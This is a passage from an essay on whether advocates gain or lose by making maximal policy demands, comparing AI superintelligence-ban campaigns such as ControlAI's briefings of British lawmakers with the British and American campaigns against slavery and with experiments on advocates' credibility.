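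The list is weak evidence that campaigning worked. An administration that opposes broad regulation imposed the export controls, and it seems unlikely that campaigners for a pause were behind that decision. AI also changed enormously between 2023 and 2026. Elmore says the public already liked the idea of a pause at the start but came to see it as more important, and events can cause that change without any campaigning. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* connects the American bill with worries about AI agents acting outside human control, and Cappelletti mentions that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had been calling for more oversight. In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning AI that builds better AI, a day after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period.

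The campaigners' contribution is clearer in the proposals themselves. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill and published the letter from the 70 lawmakers. Sobel writes of an "early warning shot" but also of joining a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules. ControlAI had prepared both a text and a list of supporters, which is roughly what campaigners should do if Kingdon's account is right. Without ControlAI, Sobel might have introduced a vaguer bill or none at all.

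On this evidence, events probably did most to create the opportunity for new policy, and campaigners did most to ensure that a ban was already among the proposals when it came. That would be a real achievement, even though many advocates had thought it unwise to ask for a ban at all. But nobody can know what would have happened in those three years without the campaigners, and the Berkeley experts may have been right that a pause was impossible in 2023, even if one is only unlikely now.

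Having a text ready helps only if the text works. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the American bill would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors' press release had stated that today's models can automate such research. On that reading, the bill would ban products already in use, which is presumably more than many of its potential supporters want. One practical benefit of introducing a bill early is that its sponsors can hear such objections when the bill has no chance of passing, rather than during the few weeks when it might.

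So far, the smaller versions are gaining support. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" that would restrict only self-improving AI and might attract Republicans. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the two sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a joint congressional committee. The British government rejected Sobel's ban but said it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, Figueiredo reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If any of these passes, it will fit the pattern Freitas-Groff found in Congress, where rejected policies tended to return in weaker form.

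### The proposals nobody remembers

The island states' demand and Ribicoff's bill are well known because they succeeded. Most rejected proposals leave much less of a record. CalMatters (2024) counted 2,403 bills that died in a two-year session of California's legislature. Only 25 of them, about 1 per cent, lost a vote, so a historian who studied only recorded defeats would overlook the others. Legislators let most of those miss a deadline, usually without giving a reason.

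This makes it very hard to tell whether preparation works. In the earlier example of 1,000 dismissed proposals, of which 20 passed, suppose that half of the 1,000 had advocates who worked on them for decades, and that ten of the successes came from each half. Preparation then made no difference, but it would still get the credit in ten of the inspiring books. To find this out, a researcher would also need the stories of the 490 proposals whose advocates worked just as long and lost. Some successes are missing from the record too, since a clause that returns in another bill ten years later may not be traceable to the person who first wrote it.

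The campaign for world government failed even though it met Friedman's conditions about as well as any proposal could. After the atomic bombings of 1945, many scientists and politicians concluded that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war. They had a crisis, detailed plans and famous supporters such as Albert Einstein. In 1949, 111 members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution that would have made a world federation a goal of American foreign policy. Congress never adopted it, and as the Cold War hardened, several state legislatures withdrew their endorsements of the idea.

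A better sample would consist of proposals written down before anyone knew whether they would be adopted. Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* contains one, a list of fourteen things he thought the US government should not be doing, including tariffs, the minimum wage, national parks and the draft. In the 1982 preface he reported that the government had stopped doing only one of them, the draft. Congress mostly ended another in 1995, when it abolished the commission that regulated railways and road haulage. Two out of fourteen in 33 years is a good record for radical proposals, but Friedman had a Nobel Prize and influence with two presidents, so the charity should probably expect to do worse.

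## Immediate and gradual demands in the campaigns against slavery

People who defend maximal proposals often point to the abolition of slavery. The British and American campaigns are a useful test because each lasted for decades and changed its main demand. British campaigners began with a limited demand and moved to immediate abolition. In the United States, the demand that won a national election was much smaller than the one abolitionists had started with.

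### The slave trade first

Slavery in the British Empire looked secure in the mid-eighteenth century. Wealth from West Indian sugar helped create a powerful lobby in Parliament, according to Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that has studied the British movement. In May 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to oppose the slave trade. The following month they discussed whether to oppose slavery itself as well, and decided that if they tried to end both, they might fail to end either.

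The committee had practical reasons for opposing the slave trade rather than slavery itself. Parliament clearly had the right to regulate trade, but its right to interfere in the colonies' internal affairs was doubtful. The navy and customs officers could stop slave ships, but nobody in London could enforce a law on a plantation. Limiting the demand to the trade also gave the committee an answer to planters who accused it of plotting emancipation. Its members still expected a ban on the trade to weaken slavery in time. They reasoned that planters who could no longer buy captives would have to treat the people they already held better, and that each improvement would bring those people closer to freedom.

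Even the smaller demand, an end to the slave trade, took twenty years to win. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade, but only after the minister Henry Dundas had inserted the word "gradually". The Commons then chose 1796 as the end date, but the House of Lords stalled, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. Historians still dispute whether Dundas rescued a motion that would otherwise have failed, or whether he delayed abolition by up to fifteen years.

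Thomas Clarkson, one of the twelve, believed that a campaign against slavery itself would have failed for years, and perhaps forever. He may well have been right about Parliament, but the committee was wrong about what would follow the ban on the slave trade. Seventeen years later, about 800,000 people in the British West Indies were still slaves.

### Heyrick's objection

In 1823 abolitionists founded the Society for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery. Its leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, proposed freeing children born after a certain date, which would have left their parents in slavery for life. The government preferred resolutions in favour of better treatment, and relied largely on planter-controlled colonial assemblies to act on them.

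The following year Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked the whole approach in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. Her opponents used the argument that had persuaded the committee in 1787, that immediate emancipation "would never be granted" and that abolitionists who asked for too much would lose everything. She replied that abolitionists were now in danger of losing everything because they had asked for too little.

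The demand for gradual emancipation had not won over the planters, who were "just as much enraged" by it as by immediate emancipation. It had also given the public time to lose interest. Heyrick thought outrage was strongest when people first learned of an evil, and would fade before a reform spread over decades was complete. She also expected a plain appeal to justice to draw more effort and sacrifice from supporters than a plan weakened to suit slaveholders.

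Heyrick was right about the planters, who treated even mild reforms as a threat. If opponents fight a small measure as hard as a large one, advocates gain little by asking for less. But this argument has little bearing on members of Parliament who owned no plantations and had no strong views, and a moderate demand is mainly meant to persuade them.

Heyrick did not rely on Parliament. She wanted people to stop buying West Indian sugar, and reckoned that slavery would collapse if one person in ten did so. This was an ingenious way around the low chance of adoption by Parliament, because shoppers could act without waiting for a majority of legislators. By June 1825 almost a quarter of Leicester's population had given up slave-grown sugar. Nationally, the boycott never came close to ending slavery, and abolition came through Parliament, the route she had dismissed.

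### From 1824 to 1830

Heyrick's demand for immediate abolition spread slowly. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, finds that provincial campaigners took up her sugar boycott well before they took up this demand. The women's society in Sheffield was the first organised group to adopt it, in 1827, but within two years its members were saying they knew too little to judge whether immediate freedom was dangerous.

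The new demand split meetings. In June 1828 a Sheffield manufacturer, Samuel Roberts, persuaded a public meeting to call for immediate abolition, but the meeting then reversed itself and restored the gradualist resolutions. Roberts started a rival petition. The women's society recorded that the two petitions attracted more signatures than ever before, though this is evidence from only one town. Elsewhere, campaigners often withdrew contentious motions to keep meetings unanimous, which probably slowed the spread of support for immediate abolition.

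It helped that "immediate" could mean several things. In 1826 a York newspaper welcomed a proposal for "immediate abolition" that would have freed women at once and everyone else over several generations. Even Roberts compared slavery to an old building that he would take down by proper means rather than blow up.

Meanwhile the gradualists were making no progress. In 1828 they could raise only 217 petitions, while Protestants outside the Church of England sent 1,362 against the laws that restricted their own civil rights. The London society then kept quiet for most of two years in the hope of concessions. This moderation damaged its leaders' credibility too. In February 1830 they learned that the colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, had taken their silence as a sign that the public no longer cared much about emancipation. They concluded that slavery might last for ages if they left matters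 to the government.

The pressure for change came largely from outside London. A Yorkshire association of religious dissenters had demanded immediate abolition since it was founded in September 1829. In May 1830 the London society dropped the reference to gradual abolition from its name, and by October it was asking for complete abolition "at the earliest possible period".

The historian David Brion Davis saw this as more than a change of tactics. In a 1962 essay, which McKivigan (2000) reprinted in *Abolitionism and American Reform*, Davis connected gradualism with an eighteenth-century faith in slow, orderly progress. He compared immediatism to a religious conversion, in which a sinner must repent now and trust God with the consequences. If Davis was right, many campaigners never compared the two demands' chances of success. The petitions are consistent with his view. Buxton counted 2,600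 in November and December 1830, and 2,200 of them came from dissenting congregations. A moral demand may have suited chapels better than the details of sugar duties did, although the congregations had also just gained practice by petitioning on their own behalf.

### Revolt, reform and the 1833 Act

By April 1831 abolitionists had sent Parliament 5,484 petitions, but the government still refused to commit itself. Some abolitionists then formed the Agency Committee, which paid lecturers to tour the country and required them to accept that slavery was a crime and must end at once. One of its founders, George Stephen, later estimated that the number of local societies rose from 200 to 1,200 in a year. Jones considers this estimate reasonable, given how many petitions came in during 1833.

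Two events then improved the chances of emancipation. At Christmas 1831 enslaved people in western Jamaica rebelled and caused more than £1 million of damage before the militias regained control. In June 1832 Parliament passed the Reform Act, which gave seats to growing industrial towns and abolished many small boroughs where rich men, including West Indian planters, had been able to buy a seat.

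The campaign contributed indirectly to the revolt. Between July and November 1831 white Jamaicans held noisy meetings against the abolitionists, and many enslaved people inferred that Britain had already freed them and that the planters were hiding it. After the revolt, white mobs destroyed the chapels of missionaries whom they blamed for it, which appalled British churchgoers. The planters' backlash strengthened the case for abolition in Britain. The enslaved people of Jamaica suffered for this, since the authorities executed more than 300 of them.

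Abolitionists restrained their campaign in early 1832 so as not to endanger the Reform Bill. Once it had passed, they pressed candidates for the new Parliament to pledge support for emancipation, and the Slavery Abolition Act received royal assent in August 1833. When it took effect a year later, children under six became free. Everyone else became an "apprentice" who was to work for a former owner, mostly without pay, for another four to six years. Parliament granted the owners £20 million and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. The government had first proposed a twelve-year apprenticeship and a £15 million loan, so abolitionists and slave owners had both won better terms. After a further campaign, apprenticeship ended for everyone in August 1838.

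Both immediatists and planters could count this as a partial victory. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement* says that agitation by immediatists resulted in the British law. Seymour Drescher also treats public pressure as central, but he emphasises the scale of petitioning across social classes rather than the wording of the demand. He was partly arguing against Eric Williams, who had claimed in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery as its sugar colonies lost their economic importance. Other historians give most weight to the revolt, which made slavery look too dangerous to keep.

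The order of events is evidence against giving the demand for immediate abolition most of the credit. Thousands of petitions failed to move the government in 1831, but similar petitions succeeded two years later, after a revolt and a new electoral system. A gradualist movement of the same size might have got a law passed under the same conditions.

But it would probably have been a weaker law. Under a scheme like Buxton's, a baby born the day before the deadline could have remained a slave into the 1880s or later. Pennsylvania passed a law of this kind in 1780, and census takers still found 64 slaves there in 1840. The change from gradual to immediate demands probably did more to shorten the transition than to create the opportunity.

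### Garrison's demand and his forecast

American abolitionists faced much worse odds. The United States had about two million enslaved people in 1830, and their owners held great power in Congress. Nearly everyone agreed that the Constitution left slavery to the states.

In *To the Public*, the 1831 editorial that launched the Boston newspaper *The Liberator*, William Lloyd Garrison demanded "the immediate enfranchisement of our slave population" and retracted the support he had given to gradual abolition in a speech eighteen months earlier. He had also once backed plans to settle Black Americans in Africa, but according to Teaching American History's introduction to the editorial, he had abandoned both gradual abolition and colonisation by 1830. *William Lloyd Garrison*, a chapter in a textbook from the Florida college FSCJ, credits the Black writers David Walker and James Forten with convincing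 him that colonisation was racist.

Garrison had little patience with people who called emancipation impractical. In April 1831 the front page of his newspaper, The Liberator, carried a quotation from the minister George Bourne, who called this claim "the most impudent hypocrisy" (reproduced in The Liberator Files, an online collection). Garrison thought slavery ought to end immediately, but he did not expect it to. That August he wrote that however earnestly abolitionists urged immediate abolition, "it will, alas! be gradual abolition in the end".

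This frankness about where he expected to end up distinguishes Garrison from a negotiator who inflates an opening demand. The historian Aileen Kraditor defended the strategy in *Means and Ends in American Abolitionism* (1969). She argued that politicians must work with existing opinion, whereas agitators try to change it, and that agitators who ask only for what is already practicable leave it unchanged. Garrison could accept that others would compromise, provided that he did not make the compromises for them.

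The formal demands were also more modest than the slogan. The American Anti-Slavery Society, which Garrison helped to found in 1833, conceded that only the slave states could abolish slavery within their borders. It hoped to persuade slaveholders that slavery was a sin, and asked Congress to act only where it had authority, above all in the District of Columbia.

### The mails and the gag rule

In the summer of 1835 the society began mailing large numbers of antislavery papers to ministers, politicians and other prominent people in the South. The campaign completely failed to persuade them. In July a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, broke into the post office, seized the papers and burned them. The postmaster general let southern postmasters withhold such mail, and President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban "incendiary" publications from the southern mail. Congress refused, but many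 southern postmasters kept withholding the papers.

The violence reached the North too. A Boston mob dragged Garrison through the streets that October, and in 1837 another in Alton, Illinois, killed the antislavery editor Elijah Lovejoy. Mobs also often attacked the homes and churches of free Black Americans, who had even less protection.

Abolitionists also sent petitions to Congress, mostly about slavery in the District of Columbia. In May 1836 the House of Representatives adopted the gag rule, under which it set aside every petition on slavery without discussion. The number of petitions then rose sharply. John Quincy Adams, a former president serving in the House, fought the rule for eight years as a violation of the right to petition, although he did not support immediate abolition.

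The votes show northern opinion shifting. The House adopted the first gag rule by 117 votes to 68. In 1840 it passed a stricter version by only 114 to 108, and in December 1844 it repealed the rule by 108 to 80. The American Anti-Slavery Society also grew, from about 200 local branches in 1835 to more than 1,300 in 1838.

Many northerners who cared little about slavery were angry that slaveholders could decide what northerners could mail or ask Congress to discuss. Their anger brought the antislavery movement allies it could not have won with moral arguments alone. But these allies were defending their own rights, and a northerner who defended the right to petition might still oppose freeing any enslaved people.

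In the South, the reaction severely damaged open debate about slavery. An 1827 count found 106 of the country's 130 antislavery societies in slave states, but ten years later almost none remained there. In January 1832, Virginia's legislature seriously debated gradual emancipation but voted 73 to 58 not to act. No southern legislature came as close again before the Civil War.

Critics blamed the immediatists for closing this route. The timing only partly supports them, because the Virginia vote came more than three years before the mailings. The vote followed Nat Turner's revolt of August 1831, which had terrified white Virginians, and rising cotton profits were making slavery more valuable every year. Most of the southern societies were also small and cautious, and many favoured colonisation. Nobody can test for backlash here by experiment, as modern researchers do. The best guess is that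 the mailings hastened the end of a debate that southern gradualists were already losing, while the response to them gained the movement a much larger audience in the North.

### The smaller demand wins votes

Garrison distrusted party politics, but other abolitionists founded the Liberty Party and nominated James Birney for president in 1840. Birney won about 7,000 votes out of 2.4 million. The party wanted the federal government to stop supporting slavery wherever it could. After two elections, many of its leaders joined antislavery Democrats and Whigs behind a narrower demand, that Congress keep slavery out of the western territories.

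| Election | Party | Main demand on slavery | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Liberty | End all federal support for slavery | 0.3% |
| 1844 | Liberty | End all federal support for slavery | 2.3% |
| 1848 | Free Soil | No slavery in the territories | 10.1% |
| 1852 | Free Soil | No slavery in the territories | 4.9% |
| 1856 | Republican | No slavery in the territories | 33.1% |
| 1860 | Republican | No slavery in the territories | 39.8% |

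The country changed as well as the demand, so the table is weaker evidence for asking for less than it appears. The United States took a vast area from Mexico in 1848, which made slavery in the territories an urgent question. In 1854 Congress opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery, and the Whig Party collapsed. The fall in 1852, when the demand was much the same as in 1848, shows how much depended on candidates and events. The narrower demand also appealed to white voters who wanted the West for themselves and had no interest in the people enslaved in the South.

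The Liberty Party may even have helped to cause these events. In 1844 the Democrat James Polk, who wanted to annex Texas as a slave state, carried New York by about 5,100 votes over the Whig Henry Clay, who was much more hesitant about annexation. Birney took nearly 16,000 votes there. If a third of his voters had chosen Clay, Clay would have become president. At the time this looked like a clear case of perversity, since antislavery votes had helped to extend slavery. But the annexation led to war with Mexico, and the war led to the quarrel over the territories that eventually produced an antislavery government. Nobody in the Liberty Party had planned this, so it is little evidence of either good or bad judgement on their part.

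James Oakes, in *Freedom National* (2012), disputes the idea that Republicans had given up on abolition. He argues that they meant to surround the slave states with free territory and withdraw federal protection for slavery until those states abolished it themselves. If he is right, the feasible measure was a slow route to abolition. Abraham Lincoln said in 1858 that a peaceful end to slavery would probably take at least a hundred years.

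Southern leaders saw the threat, and seven states seceded after Lincoln's election although he had promised not to touch slavery where it already existed. They left the Union over the smaller demand, as Heyrick might have predicted. In March 1861, Congress proposed a constitutional amendment to permanently protect slavery in the states, hoping to reassure the South. Less than five years later, after a war that had killed at least 620,000 soldiers, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery without compensation.

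### Two campaigns with one ending

British abolitionists had a law within about three years of hardening their demand, so asking for more does not always lose everything. Smaller demands were useful too, since the 1807 Act stopped British ships from carrying captives across the Atlantic. The fury of the opposition depended little on the size of the request. West Indian planters and southern politicians fiercely resisted even limited measures because they expected larger ones to follow.

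It is much harder to say how much difference the immediatists made. Moderates and radicals worked at the same time, often in the same towns, and we can't observe the same campaign without one of them. Both cases are also famous partly because slavery ended. By 1888 it had ended everywhere else in the Americas too, usually without a mass movement for immediate abolition. France had mainly a small, gradualist movement that achieved little before the revolution of 1848. The new government then abolished slavery within weeks.

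The demand for immediate abolition may therefore have mattered mostly by bringing freedom forward. That could still have been a large benefit. If the switch to this demand in Britain had only a 5 per cent chance of freeing 800,000 people one year earlier, its expected benefit was 40,000 years of freedom. In the United States, where four million people were enslaved by 1860, each year mattered even more. But an American estimate would also have to include the immediatists' effect on the chance of civil war, and historians disagree even on whether they made it more likely.

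## Seriousness and credibility with policymakers

Officials draw conclusions from what advocates ask for, as the British colonial secretary did from the abolitionists' silence in 1830. When the tobacco charity calls for a ban on cigarettes, the minister may decide that its staff know something alarming, have misread the evidence, or are posturing to please donors.

### What a demand tells an official

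Suppose an official thinks the charity is 60 per cent likely to be well informed, 20 per cent likely to be misinformed and 20 per cent likely to be posturing. If the facts justify a ban, a well-informed charity will call for one 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise it never will. A misinformed or posturing charity will call for a ban 30 per cent of the time whatever the facts are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

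> Trust after the demand = chance that the charity is well informed and makes the demand ÷ chance that it makes the demand at all

The demand raises trust from 60 to 68 per cent for an official who thinks the facts are 70 per cent likely to justify a ban. The top of the fraction is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.252. The possibility that the advocate is misinformed or posturing adds 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 to the bottom, so trust becomes 0.252 ÷ 0.372, or 68 per cent. For an official who puts the chance at 10 per cent, the same demand lowers trust to 23 per cent.

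The result also depends on whether the charity loses anything by making the demand. If calling for a ban meant losing a government grant, a posturing charity might do it only 5 per cent of the time, while a sincere one, informed or not, might do it as often as before.

| Official's initial belief that the facts justify a ban | Trust before | Trust after a free demand | Trust after a costly demand |
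|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 68% | 78% |
| 40% | 60% | 55% | 67% |
| 10% | 60% | 23% | 34% |

The cost determines whether the demand helps or harms the charity's reputation with the undecided official in the middle row. The cost does much less to win over the sceptic, because giving up a grant shows that the charity is sincere but doesn't show that it is right. After the costly demand, the sceptic thinks there is a 57 per cent chance that the charity is misinformed.

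A demand can also make an official take the policy more seriously while trusting the advocate less. When the sceptic's trust in the charity falls to 23 per cent, their belief that the facts justify a ban still rises from 10 to 31 per cent, because the charity may still know what it is talking about. But the official will then be less likely to believe the charity's later figures on shop licences.

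### Mild requests about grave dangers

According to the *consistency argument*, asking for too little also damages credibility, because officials may conclude that a charity doesn't believe its own warnings if it asks only for shop licences.

The model supports this up to a point. If the charity asks for less than a ban, the sympathetic official's belief that the facts justify a ban falls from 70 to 58 per cent. But it falls only to 68 per cent if officials know that well-informed charities usually ask for what they can get, and call for a justified ban only 10 per cent of the time. Ministers who deal with lobbyists every week presumably expect some tactical moderation, so they should learn little from a mild request.

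Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's essay on courage, applies the consistency argument to SB 1047, the AI bill that California's governor vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. He says the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports, and he thinks it looked "fishy" for people who feared extinction to ask for so little. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who worried about falling behind China, and J.D. Vance, who worried that regulation would protect large companies from competitors. Soares thinks such remarks show that politicians believed they were hearing about an ordinary industry.

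A friend of Soares who helped write the California bill concluded instead that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concedes that each of them could interpret the evidence to support the view they already held. The reactions of Cruz and Vance are also weak evidence, because neither could vote on a California bill.

### Experiments on scientists who advocate

Most experiments on advocates' credibility have used scientists, who have a reputation for impartiality to lose. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues published one in which 1,235 Americans each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from a report of a new finding to a call for a specific policy. dana1981 (2017) reports in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* that the scientist's credibility did not fall when he called for a "strong effort" against climate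 change or for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants.

In the publisher's summary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warns that the findings are not "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions. None of the six statements was a maximal proposal, so the experiment can't show how people would react to one. The nuclear result suggests that advocating a contentious policy can harm the speaker's credibility even if the policy is fairly conventional.

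In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by a scientist on one of four topics. Some read only a warning, while others read the same warning followed by a proposal for a mild law or a controversial mandate. For flu, the mild law would put up signs about hand washing, and the mandate would require every American to get a flu shot every year. The table shows how much each proposal changed the scientist's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with the warning alone.

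| Topic | Mild law | Controversial mandate | How controversial readers found the mandate (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 | 3.64 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 | 3.51 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 | 3.25 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 | 3.20 |

Only four of these changes are statistically clear: the drop for compulsory flu shots, both gains for severe weather, and the gain for the mild climate law. Demanding a policy therefore did not generally make the scientist less credible than stating a danger did. But the more controversial the mandate was, the worse the scientist did. Four topics would fall into that order by luck 1 time in 24, but if the pattern is real, it suggests that proposing a ban most people oppose would hurt the proposer's credibility.

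The results also give the consistency argument little support. If mild requests made people doubt a warning, the scientist should have scored higher with the mandate than with the mild law. Averaged over the four topics, the scientist scored 0.17 points lower with the mandate, about an eighth of a standard deviation. However, a sign about hand washing is not an absurdly small response to flu, so the experiment doesn't test the extreme mismatch Soares has in mind.

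#### Practising what one preaches

An advocate's own conduct can affect their credibility far more than the policy they advocate. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, had 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a leading climate researcher. When an audience member asked about his home, the researcher described either a modest one with green electricity or a large one with a high energy bill. On a scale from −1 to +1, his credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. In the team's similar 2016 experiment, the averages were 0.55 and 0.00.

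Part of this gap comes from the questionnaire, because one of its six items was about whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. That item alone could produce a difference of up to 0.33. Support for the policy he recommended is a better test, and it fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. His choice of policy mattered much less to his credibility. Recommending nuclear power or a stable population, the two least popular ideas, lowered it by less than 0.07, about a sixth of the effect of the large home.

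Researchers who had cut their energy use recovered their credibility. According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, people also reacted more strongly to researchers' home energy use than to their flying, although flying adds much more to their emissions. An audience may therefore punish the inconsistency it can most easily picture. An anti-tobacco charity whose pension fund owned cigarette shares would probably lose more trust over the shares than over calling for a ban.

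#### Scientists who protest

*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that tested protest as well as speech. In one, 491 Americans rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, but equally persuasive. In a second, with 636 people, a scientist's civil disobedience also lowered trust in their whole field. Each participant read about both an activist and a non-activist, which probably made the difference easier to notice.

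*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that a scientist who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling lost no credibility among 2,856 Americans, but the scientist's presence didn't reduce support for drilling either. Thürmer and colleagues point out that the study compared scientists who joined the protest with scientists who only endorsed it, so it can't show whether either group lost credibility by taking a side.

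Two other findings that Thürmer and colleagues review fit the Bayesian model. After the 2017 March for Science in the United States, liberals thought better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them. In an experiment, reading about a scientist who had been arrested at a protest made college students more worried about climate change, as one would expect if an arrest is a costly signal. But those students already leaned left, and a minister might react more like the sceptical official. All of these studies measured the reactions of the public, who don't have to work with the speaker again.

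### The dispute over candour in AI policy

AI policy advocates disagree about how officials react to radical proposals. tlevin thinks such proposals can discredit an advocate's allies because policymakers have so little time that they rely heavily on signs of credibility and consensus. tlevin's example is a 2023 article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres. tlevin regularly hears people mention "bombing datacenters", which sometimes seems to make milder ideas look reasonable but is often cited as evidence that the advocates are socially clumsy and don't understand politics.

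Another advocate replied that none of some 20 to 40 policymakers asked what makes a meeting a waste of time had mentioned radical ideas. The nearest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen, for example because it needed a particular committee's approval. Officials may have been too polite to tell a radical visitor that radicalism was the problem. tlevin also answered that radicalism and ignorance of procedure tend to go together, because creating a new agency to license AI systems involves far more procedure than amending an existing law, which gives an advocate more chances to look ignorant.

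Soares thinks advocates greatly overestimate the danger of speaking plainly. At one dinner, he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran build a nuclear weapon. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years.

His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. People who like the book's warning may not support its policy, and officials who agree only in private can't yet help pass anything.

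Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem plainly, which he thinks people can do politely. One critic in the replies to MIRI's essay accepts this but objects to treating contested claims as obvious, because listeners may then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue. The objection seems right for a sceptical official, who starts with the most doubts about the speaker.

tlevin and Soares are closer than they first appear. tlevin approved of the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and of the researcher Geoffrey Hinton's decision to leave Google and speak about the dangers. Neither involved telling a government to take a specific radical step. Most of the evidence that Soares offers also concerns people's reactions to a stated danger. It gives advocates a reason to tell an official how worried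 they are, but much less reason to expect a good response to a demand for a ban.

#### Whether silence is a lie

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, say that many people in AI safety privately want all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly promote milder measures such as companies' own safety policies. They consider it lying to hide a belief in ways that predictably mislead others, whatever the intention.

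They also think this silence makes coordination harder. Politicians and investors told them their view was a minority one even within AI safety, because few others had publicly called for a stop. This is another example of Kuran's preference falsification, but here the advocates are the ones hiding their views.

One commenter replied that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this deceives nobody unless they misrepresent their preference elsewhere. Another commenter doubted that most of the silent people agreed with Leahy and Gabe, and worried that the proposed norm would lead people to accuse those who simply disagreed of secret dishonesty.

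The minimum-wage reply answers the charge of lying but not the point about coordination. If everyone who wants $20 only ever mentions $15, a legislator who would support $20 will think nobody else would. Advocates can largely fix this by publishing their first choice once and stating it when asked. They can spend the rest of their time on $15.

### ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers

ControlAI has the most detailed record of telling politicians about extinction risk face to face. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. ControlAI asked the parliamentarians to support a short statement whose first sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI".

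When ControlAI first showed the statement to some MPs and staff, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. The first ten were the hardest to recruit, and after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues. The number of signatures is good evidence that those first MPs and staff were wrong, and the way support grew resembles the cascades in Kuran's model. García Martínez says that deepfakes and the speed of AI development also made the subject easier to raise.

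The statement is blunt about the danger but calls only for the government to keep its promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". ControlAI raised the idea of banning superintelligence later, as politicians came to understand the problem. The signatures therefore show that British politicians will sign an alarming claim, but they don't show that these politicians would have signed a call for a ban at a first meeting. They also count against a strong version of the consistency argument, since the mild request didn't stop these politicians from taking the warning seriously.

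lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. There had been more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after one. About three staff did this work. The assessment discloses a conflict of interest, because its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

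A comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns found that ControlAI was among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. It recruited about 94 a year, or 75 if the count starts with García Martínez's first briefings, while the climate campaign Zero Hour recruited about 45. But only about half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in its first year, compared with about 46 for ControlAI in sixteen months. Campaigns on different subjects are hard to compare, however, and the People's Pledge had a familiar cause and a sympathetic press.

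To find out whether candour helped, ControlAI would need a second group of politicians who heard a milder message from the same staff. Comparisons with other campaigns cannot show this. If ControlAI had randomly divided 160 meetings between the two messages, it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 22 percentage points in the share who signed. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation.

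*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July that politicians in London increasingly think it should. More than 70 MPs and peers backed the bill to ban superintelligence in September, not many fewer than the 93 who had signed the milder statement by May. The two lists may contain many different people, but their similar sizes suggest that many politicians who would sign a warning will later support a ban.

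## When one measure displaces another

A charity that keeps the minister's trust while calling for a ban on cigarettes can still damage the licensing bill. The ban campaign may use money and volunteers that would have gone to licensing. It may split the people who want tougher tobacco laws, so that some campaign against licensing as too weak. Or the ban's supporters may hold the deciding votes on the bill and refuse to pass it.

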